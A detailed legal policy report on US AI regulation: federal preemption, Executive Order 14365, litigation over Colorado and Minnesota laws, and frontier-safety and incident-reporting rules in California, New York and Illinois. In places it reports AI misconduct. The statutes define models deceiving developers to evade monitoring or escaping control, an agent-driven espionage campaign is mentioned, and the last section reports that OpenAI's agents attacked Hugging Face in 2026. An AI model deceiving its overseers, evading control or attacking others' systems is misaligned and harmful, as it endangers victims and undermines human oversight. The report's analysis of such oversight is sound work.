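The federal government cannot order states to run its programmes. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made local law enforcement officers do background checks on handgun buyers. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), it struck down a federal law that barred states from authorising sports betting, because Congress also cannot forbid states to pass laws. Congress can displace state AI laws, but only by regulating companies or giving them rights.

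Under the same principle, Congress could not make a state agency inspect AI laboratories for CAISI or check water systems for CISA. It could offer the state money to do so, or apply a general rule to both states and companies. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Court upheld federal privacy limits on driver records that covered both state agencies and private resellers.

A state has more freedom when it buys than when it regulates, because the dormant Commerce Clause does not restrict a state acting as an ordinary market participant. *Reeves v. Stake* (1980) allowed South Dakota to favour its own residents when selling cement from a plant it owned. A state may likewise choose software to meet its own security needs.

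This buyer's exception has limits. Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law, but the Supreme Court held in *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986) that the state was in effect punishing them, which was the job of federal officials. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Court struck down a Massachusetts law restricting purchases from companies doing business in Burma, because Congress had given the President flexible control over sanctions. Purchasing conditions are legally safest when they concern the product the state is buying and the data it will handle. Conditions on how the vendor treats its other customers look more like regulation.

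### Executive Order 14365

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and objects to fifty different sets of state rules. It does not and could not declare any state law void, because an executive order directs federal officials and displaces state law only where a statute or the Constitution gives the President that power. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that even a presidential memorandum meant to carry out an international court's judgment could not override Texas's rules of criminal procedure.

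The order relies on lawsuits, money and federal agencies instead. Section 3 calls for an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The task force can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that the attorney general considers it unlawful for another reason. Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force in a January 2026 memo, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. Companies still have to obey a state law until the task force persuades a judge to block it.

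Section 4 required the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list had to include laws that force models to alter truthful output and laws that may unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information. The list was due by 11 March, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The order itself names only Colorado's law.

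Section 5 of the order ties federal money to the list. Congress created the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment programme in 2021, with about $42 billion, to extend internet access. The order directs the Commerce Department, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", to make states with listed laws ineligible for the programme's non-deployment funds, which pay for things other than building networks. Other agencies must consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants. A state that already had such a law could keep a grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant lasted.

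That last phrase about federal law could be a serious constraint. Congress must authorise the conditions on federal grants and state them clearly enough for states to know what they are accepting. The conditions must also relate to the programme's purpose and must not coerce states. In 2018 a federal appeals court in California ruled that President Trump could not use an earlier order to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement, because Congress had not authorised the condition. The administration can argue that the current order cites sections of the broadband statute, and that state AI rules might slow the growth of services that use the new networks. But it would have to show that those sections let it refuse a state money because of a law about AI.

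The order also gives tasks to two independent agencies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. But an agency can preempt state law only within the powers Congress has given it, and the FCC's powers concern communications. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state rules that require changes to a model's truthful output.

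Under Section 8, White House advisers are to draft a national AI law, but not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure, or states' own purchase and use of AI. Cybersecurity is not among these exceptions. The exceptions apply only to the draft, so they do not stop the task force from suing over a procurement rule, although they suggest that such a suit is unlikely.

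### The suits over Colorado and Minnesota

Colorado passed its AI Act, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care against discrimination in areas such as hiring, housing and health care, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It did not concern cyberattacks. The legislature later postponed the act's start to 30 June 2026.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, describes four claims:

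- The act violated the First Amendment by forcing xAI to change what its model, Grok, would say and to make disclosures about bias.
- It regulated business outside Colorado, where xAI has no offices.
- Its main terms were too vague.
- It denied equal protection by exempting systems meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

According to The National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), xAI objected that the act would apply to a system that affected even one Colorado resident. *Ross* makes that argument harder to win. xAI also brought a *Pike* claim.

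The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later and filed its own complaint. CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law* reports that the department objected to Colorado making companies guard against unintended discrimination while allowing some discrimination to promote diversity. This equal protection claim would be of little use against a cyber safety law with no such exemption. xAI's first two claims could be adapted to such a law more easily, as could its third if the legislature left terms like "severe risk" undefined.

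No judge ruled on any of these claims before Colorado changed the law. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved a pause that xAI and the state had jointly requested. Under the terms reported in Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026), Attorney General Phil Weiser would not start enforcing the act until at least 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI could wait to file that request until 28 days after the state adopted final rules for the act or its replacement.

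The state then replaced the act with SB 26-189, which covers automated decision-making and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that Weiser had scheduled a 26 October hearing on the new rules and that xAI's case was still open. The National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) attributed the rewrite partly to pressure from the Trump administration. But a group convened by the governor had proposed a narrower law on 17 March, three weeks before xAI sued, and legislators had already delayed the original. The suits probably added to doubts that state officials already had about the act.

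In a later case, xAI challenged a Minnesota law banning AI tools that turn ordinary photographs of people into nude images, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. The company sued on 27 July, days before the law took effect, and the Justice Department supported xAI (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September the judge refused to block the law. AI Challenge Watch's case tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), records that the judge faulted xAI for waiting nearly three months to sue, saw no irreparable harm and found that the public interest was strongly on the state's side. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the First Amendment, the main constitutional question, and the company appealed the same day.

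### The FTC's proposed statement

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed, by two votes to none, the statement that the executive order had asked for. The *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, to companies that market AI. The FTC's theory is that customers expect accurate answers, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers a model towards an ideological goal. A state law that forces such steering would then conflict with federal law. In announcing the proposal, the FTC (2026) described Colorado's act as such a law and called it "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

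The proposal has several weaknesses as a basis for preemption. As a policy statement, it creates no legal obligations. Colorado had also repealed the law that the proposal criticised (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). And according to Mondaq's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC accepts that a company can avoid liability by telling customers plainly what its model aims to do. If so, a company could often obey both the state law and the FTC Act by changing its model's output and disclosing the change. But the FTC would require a disclosure prominent enough to change what customers expect, and a line in the terms of service might not be enough.

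Civil liberties groups objected for a different reason. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argued that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth and asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

The FTC's proposed policy statement poses little danger to state cyber rules, even if the agency adopts it unchanged. Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) notes that the statement does not prohibit limits meant to prevent cyberattacks. A model that refuses to write an exploit is withholding help, not giving a false answer.

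### Four measures put to the tests

The table rates the legal risk of four hypothetical measures, on the assumption that Congress has passed no new AI law.

| Measure | Preemption | Interstate commerce | First Amendment | Overall exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State licence before a frontier model's release | Moderate | High | High | Highest |
| Duty to publish a safety policy and report incidents | Low to moderate | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
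| Patching deadline for water utilities | Low | Low | Very low | Low |
| Security condition in state contracts | Low | Very low | Low | Low |

**A licence before release.** A state might forbid developers to offer a new frontier model to residents until a state board approves it. Of the four measures, this is the most exposed to legal challenge, because a developer could attack it on several grounds at once. Courts are deeply suspicious of rules that require official permission before publication. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) struck down a film censorship scheme that lacked quick decisions and prompt court review. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that computer source code is protected speech, and a developer would try to extend that to a model's parameters. The state would reply that it is regulating what a tool can do, such as break into a network, and not what anybody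 says, but neither side can be confident of winning that argument.

The commerce problem is also serious because developers usually release a model nationwide. One slow board could delay the release for customers in every state, and fifty boards might reach different decisions. The state has a stronger defense under *Ross* if its rule covers only sales to its own residents and companies can comply by not selling there. But under *Pike*, a judge might doubt the local benefit because attackers could get a similar model from abroad.

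Preemption is a smaller risk for now, because the June 2026 order on new models does not forbid a state licence. The risk would increase if the board blocked a model that federal agencies wanted defenders to have, or approved one that the Commerce Department had restricted. The department could then claim that the state was obstructing a national security decision.

**A duty to publish and report.** California and New York already have similar laws. The main legal risk is a First Amendment challenge. A state can reduce that risk by asking for the company's own safety policy and facts about incidents, rather than opinions on disputed subjects. Reports sent privately to a regulator are probably easier to defend than forced public statements, although a court could still treat them as compelled speech. Private reporting would also keep details of unpatched flaws from attackers.

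Interstate commerce is a weaker objection to a state disclosure duty, because one policy can satisfy several states and nobody has to wait for permission. The federal government is still likely to take an interest, since Executive Order 14365 specifically mentions compelled disclosure and directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a standard on the same subject. If Congress gave an agency clear authority to set that standard, it could preempt the state's duty.

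**A patching deadline for water utilities.** Water supply is a local service that states have long supervised for public health. A state rule that utilities must install critical patches within, say, seven days would compel no speech and burden few people outside the state. Federal law requires larger water systems to assess their cyber risks but sets no patching deadline, so a utility could comply with both federal law and the state rule. The rule would need exceptions for zero-days and for equipment that would be dangerous to restart without testing. It could not bind a water system that the federal government runs, for example on a military base.

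A dispute over funding is more likely. A small town might argue that the legislature violated the state's own constitution by requiring something expensive without paying for it. Some state constitutions restrict such mandates, and the federal doctrines would not help the state against that claim.

A state could buy an AI service only if the vendor tests it for known flaws, keeps access records and reports breaches within 72 hours. The dormant Commerce Clause would hardly restrict these terms, because the state is choosing what to buy for itself. A vendor that dislikes them can decline the contract. The legal risk increases if the state refuses to deal with any company that sells an unsafe model to anyone, anywhere. Under *Gould*, the state would then seem to be using its budget to regulate. The vendor could also bring a First Amendment claim if the condition restricted what it said outside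 the contract.

### Limits that have nothing to do with the Constitution

A state can have the legal power to regulate a model but lack the knowledge to do it well. States have no assured access to the NSA's classified assessments of new models. Some state officials hold security clearances, but a clearance doesn't entitle them to see a particular document. States can read the reports that AISI and CAISI publish, but these sometimes come too late to affect a release. A state could also require developers to hand over their own test results, but the state would then depend on the companies it was checking.

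Few states have people who could judge those results. Even AISI, a national institute devoted to such work, needed months to build a single simulation. A state licensing board would need comparable skills and expensive computing power, and it would compete with developers for the same small group of experts. Several states could share a testing team or require an outside audit, but someone in government would still have to understand the findings well enough to act on them. A water regulator needs far less expertise to check whether a utility installed a patch.

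State orders also have little effect on developers abroad. A state court can hear a case against a company only if the company has a sufficient connection to the state, and a judgment against a Chinese company with no American assets may be impossible to collect. A state cannot recall an open-weight model either. It can ban the model from its own agencies and restrict what utilities connect to their control systems, but neither step stops a criminal from running the model on a private computer. A patching deadline makes the target harder to break into, whichever model the criminal uses.

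## State laws that regulate frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois directly regulate the companies that train frontier models. Their laws require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, follow it, and give the state some information in confidence. None of the three laws lets the state decide whether a company may release a model.

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, takes effect the same day, but its most important duties begin a year later.

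### How the laws came about

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, outsiders evaluate models, the law protect whistleblowers, and government collect incident reports. It also advised against relying on computing power alone to decide which models to regulate.

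SB 53 followed in September 2025 and adopted key elements of the report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluation, but it does not require them to undergo any.

The first version of New York's bill went further and would have barred a developer from releasing a model that the developer judged to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and agreed on changes with the legislature. The amended act has no ban on releases, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the result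 as an alignment with California's law.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. He said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

A Republican legislator in Utah, Doug Fiefia, proposed a similar law in early 2026. His bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish one plan for preventing catastrophic harm and another for protecting children, and would have protected employees who reported dangers. The White House told a Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it categorically opposed the bill and considered it unfixable. Executive Order 14365 has an exception for child safety, but it did not protect this bill, which also covered frontier models. The bill was withdrawn, and since then only states with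 Democratic governors have passed laws of this kind.

### What developers must do

All three laws use the same test for coverage. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A frontier developer with $200 million in revenue would have to publish basic facts about a new frontier model and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It would not need a safety policy or face the main penalties, which apply only to large developers.

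The table compares the duties of large developers. It draws on the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
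|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety policy and audit from January 2028 |
| What the developer publishes | Safety policy; report on each new model | Safety policy; report on each new model | Safety policy; report on each new model; redacted audit report |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
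| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
| Who sues for the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

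The statutes call a developer's safety policy a "frontier AI framework". The policy must explain how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover risks from the developer's own use of its models. The developer must review the policy every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. California and Illinois require a description of how the developer "approaches" these subjects. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which may make a vague policy less likely to satisfy the law there.

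A large developer must report on each new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The report is due by the time the company deploys the model. Deployment includes giving a model to any third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A restricted release like that of Claude Mythos Preview would therefore probably require a report.

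The developer may publish this report on the day of release, so state security teams can't count on it for advance warning. SB 53 did not require OpenAI's early announcement about GPT-6 Astra.

**Confidential summaries.** Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Summaries are due every three months by default. California lets developers choose another reasonable schedule, while New York and Illinois must agree to any alternative. The summaries partly cover dangers that arise before release, such as the Hugging Face break-in during OpenAI's testing. In California, they go to the emergency services office that houses Cal-CSIC, but only staff with a specific need to know may see them.

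**Whistleblowers.** SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to each person who makes one. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

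This protection may not cover an engineer who discovers a danger outside their own duties, though California's general whistleblower law still applies. New York's amended act has no such section, so employees must rely on general employment law. An earlier text of Illinois's SB 315, posted by the General Assembly, has protections similar to California's and adds the state emergency agency to the bodies employees may approach, but it lacks California's rule on the burden of proof. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger duties on internal whistleblower reporting among the distinctive features of the law Pritzker signed.

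### How well the laws cover cyberattacks

Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk", so the definition of that term decides how useful the laws are against cyberattacks. All three states define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two results in a single incident: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

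- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as theft or extortion, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

On cyberattacks, each of the three statutes refers to "conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision that is either a cyberattack" or the equivalent of certain crimes. The definition therefore apparently excludes a model that helps a person break into a power company if the person stays meaningfully in charge, although it covers a model that helps a person build a biological weapon.

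If a criminal asks a model to write an exploit, then chooses the targets and runs the attack himself, the risk is outside the cyber part of the definition, however much damage the attack might do. If he instead gives an AI agent a list of hospitals and leaves it running overnight, the definition probably applies. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is harder to classify, because the agent apparently did most of the work but humans stepped in at a few points. A developer could call that meaningful intervention, and an attorney general could reply that approving a few steps is not supervision.

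The definition will cover more attacks as models need less human direction. In the UK's Zero Energy test, for example, the models received only an objective. But people probably still direct many of the attacks that states face now, at least in part.

The statutes also exclude information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. If someone has already posted a working exploit online, a model that reproduces it adds no catastrophic risk as the statutes define it. The exclusion is reasonable for a single exploit, but it does not account for how much faster an agent can find and attack vulnerable systems.

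The damage thresholds narrow the laws further. All three laws set them at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Some accounts of the RAISE Act give a figure of 100 serious injuries, which comes from the bill before its amendment. The $1 billion threshold is very high for an attack on a public body. Baltimore put the cost of a 2019 ransomware attack at about $18 million, less than 2% of that amount. The threshold also applies to a single incident. If criminals used one model in separate attacks on 1,000 towns, each costing $2 million, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would come close to the threshold.

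Property includes intangible property, so stolen or destroyed data may count towards the $1 billion, but a fall in a company's share price does not. The statutes do not specify how to value a week-long loss of benefit payments or ambulance dispatch. An attack on a hospital network or a chemical plant could instead meet the test through deaths and injuries.

Computing power is an imperfect measure of cyber ability. A model trained with less than 10^26 operations isn't covered, even if it can find software flaws as well as a larger one. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose a catastrophic risk in future and need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027.

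To cover human attackers, a legislature could treat expert-level help with a cyberattack on critical infrastructure the same way as expert-level help with a weapon. The law would then apply to more of the likely attacks, but it would be harder to apply because the same request may come from a criminal or from a defender testing a hospital's network.

### What the laws leave to the developer

The statutes require developers to set thresholds for dangerous abilities but do not specify the levels, so OpenAI can keep its own definition of a "Critical" cyber model. A company may also weaken its policy if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days and still meets the statute's other requirements. It breaks the law if it ignores its policy, but not merely for having a weak one.

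This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards is almost impossible to break, while a specific promise, such as keeping a model away from the internet until it passes a named test, is easy to enforce. The ban on misleading statements only partly offsets this incentive, since it does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

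New York has the most room to raise its standards without a new statute. Its office may write rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. California's emergency services office may make rules that let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal standard, but SB 53 gives it no general power to require more of them.

New York and Illinois bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current registration filing. The filing covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. This requirement resembles a licence, but the acts do not allow officials to reject a filing because they consider a model unsafe. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day in New York, and an earlier version of the Illinois act set the same amount. Each state also charges developers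 a share of the cost of administering its law.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A contract that required secrecy about a model made for a federal agency might therefore limit what California could learn.

### Outside checks on developers

Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as an addition to earlier laws that relied on developers' own documents. Large developers must hire an outside auditor each year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model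 safety.

The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the act's rules on its safety policy, model reports and public statements. The policy is binding, so the audit also covers whether the company followed it. The audit report must describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and explain the auditor's methods. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on company premises and may forbid copying.

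Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state emergency agency and the attorney general also receive a redacted version. The developer may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity or national security. These redactions could hide an unpatched flaw from attackers, but could also prevent the state from checking the auditor's work.

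The audit would probably catch a developer that never ran a test it had promised, but it might miss one whose test was too easy, because under the statute the auditor assesses compliance and not whether a model is safe enough to release.

California took a different approach in two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, CIO Dive reported. Neither requires frontier developers to undergo an audit. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff and is independent of the companies it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending an organisation for conflicts of interest, false statements or poor security.

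Developers do not have to use these organisations. Their main incentive to hire one may come from lawsuits. If somebody sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

From January 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to join a public register before they sell or conduct audits of the internal controls that an AI developer needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The state can investigate complaints, remove auditors from the register and refer cases to the attorney general. Registered auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, which would have given them less reason to favor a company they hoped to work for.

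California has rules for auditors but does not require frontier developers to be audited. Illinois does require audits, but sets only general requirements for auditors' competence and independence. The first Illinois audits are due in 2028, just as California finishes its criteria and a year before its register opens. Illinois could still adopt California's criteria later, and SB 813 directs the California agency to accept reports prepared under similar rules where practicable.

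### Evidence of effect

SB 53 is the only one of the three laws that has been in force long enough to provide any evidence of its effects. The most visible result is a set of published safety policies, such as the compliance framework Anthropic issued in December 2025, which covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. But the legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing such policies voluntarily. The clear change under SB 53 is that a large developer can now face a penalty for breaking its own policy.

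OpenAI's release of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 led to the first prominent dispute about that change. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, a step the company described as a precaution. Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The group said that the framework required safeguards against a High model acting deceptively or undermining human control, and that OpenAI released the model without them.

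OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined High cyber abilities with the ability to work independently over long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do that. The company said it was confident it had complied with SB 53, and promised to clarify the wording.

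The complaint was possible because OpenAI had published both its policy and its assessment of the model, so outsiders could compare them. But the dispute depends on what OpenAI meant by its own policy, and much of the evidence about the model's independence also came from OpenAI. SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not failures to follow the policy, so an honest misreading would not automatically excuse the company. The attorney general would still have to persuade a court that the Midas Project's reading was correct.

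California's Department of Justice would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by December 2026. This is weak evidence about whether the state is enforcing the law, since investigations are often confidential and the law took effect less than a year ago. More information should become available after 1 January 2027, when California begins issuing annual reports on safety incidents and whistleblower complaints.

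### Objections to the laws

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of California's attorney general. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute supports this criticism, because a private group raised the issue. The penalties are also small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, and the companies at the frontier earn far more.

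Disclosure still has some value. The Midas Project could test OpenAI's conduct against a promise only because OpenAI had published a policy. A false public statement about catastrophic risk can also lead to a penalty, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to check its claims. Officials learn from the confidential summaries about risks they would otherwise not see. Illinois's audits will reduce the dependence on tips, at least where a company has made a promise specific enough to check. These measures would not stop a developer that openly decided to accept a high risk.

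Companies object more to the cost of following several laws at once. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reported that TechNet and other trade groups opposed SB 53 unless it was amended, but cautioned that some groups might not have updated their positions after late changes. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, warn that Illinois has added to an emerging patchwork of state AI laws.

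On frontier safety, however, the differences are fairly small so far. Davis Wright Tremaine observes that the three laws follow the same core template. A developer can publish one policy and use it in all three states if it is detailed enough for New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* advises companies to check whether their existing frameworks already meet some of New York's requirements. California and Illinois also stop their cities and counties from adding their own frontier safety rules. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue, which can afford a little extra paperwork.

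The extra costs come mainly from the registrations, the fees and Illinois's audit. They would grow if other states adopted different definitions or required separate audits. Congress could remove the duplication with a single national standard, and Illinois's law allows the state to accept an equivalent federal standard that includes independent audits. Without a national standard, a fourth state could keep costs down by copying the shared definitions and accepting the Illinois audit report. It would need its own wording on cyberattacks to cover models that help human attackers.

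## How states learn of AI cyber incidents

California is currently the only state that requires frontier developers to report dangerous events involving their models. New York and Illinois will do the same from 1 January 2027. All three laws cover only a "critical safety incident". They define this term so narrowly that no report is publicly known for any of four prominent cases in 2026 in which AI agents entered, probed or misused other people's systems. State officials learned of those cases mainly because a company chose to disclose them.

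### From the event to the state's response

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
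- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Only the rule on deception applies before any harm occurs. The rule on catastrophic risk seems to require harm that passes the casualty or $1 billion damage threshold in that term's definition.

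A developer must report an incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours, but that authority can be another body, such as the police, instead of Cal OES.

The deadline for reporting to Cal OES runs from discovery, so a developer that monitors its agents badly has more time after an incident to report it. Suppose a developer loses control of an agent, which disrupts hospital equipment and injures a patient on 1 March, and the developer finds out on 10 March. If other patients are in imminent danger, it must alert an authority by 11 March, but its report to Cal OES is not due until 25 March, 24 days after the injury.

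A developer's incident report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It does not have to name the victim or include the technical details that other security teams would need to search their own networks. Developers file the report through a portal run by Cal-CSIC. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, members of the public can also report incidents there in confidence.

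Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. Either Cal OES or the attorney general may send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The law does not require anyone to investigate, warn the victim or alert local governments. It does not list cities or other states as recipients, although Cal-CSIC could presumably write its own warning without sharing the report.

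The public cannot obtain incident reports under California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and governor an annual summary with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. If few events meet the definition of an incident, the summary will contain little information.

Reports to the federal government could eventually replace those to California. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer could then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead of the state's, and would violate SB 53 if it failed to do so. Because guidance documents qualify, this could happen without an act of Congress. But the federal standard does not have to require that California receive the reports, so the state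 could lose its own source of information.

### How New York and Illinois differ

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovery of the incident | A determination that an incident occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief |
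| Deadline if there is imminent danger to people | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the ordinary report | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and attorney general |
| First annual summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |
| State gets a copy if a federal report counts instead | Not required | Required | Not required |

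The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's act cover the same four kinds of incident as California's law. New York and Illinois will therefore get reports about the same narrow group of events, though sooner than California will. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the 72-hour deadline among the provisions that differ markedly from California's law.

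A company may need weeks to establish exactly what an agent did, but New York and Illinois do not let it wait for that investigation to finish. It must report once it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. In the hospital example, if the developer knew enough on 10 March, it would have to report to both states by 13 March.

New York's office may pass reports to "other governmental entities", which could include a city or another state. Illinois and California list only state bodies and the federal government as recipients.

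### Four events of 2026

Even a capable victim of an AI cyberattack may be unable to tell a state who attacked it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report of that August. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, according to KQED. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Hugging Face had tried to trace the attack with American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*.

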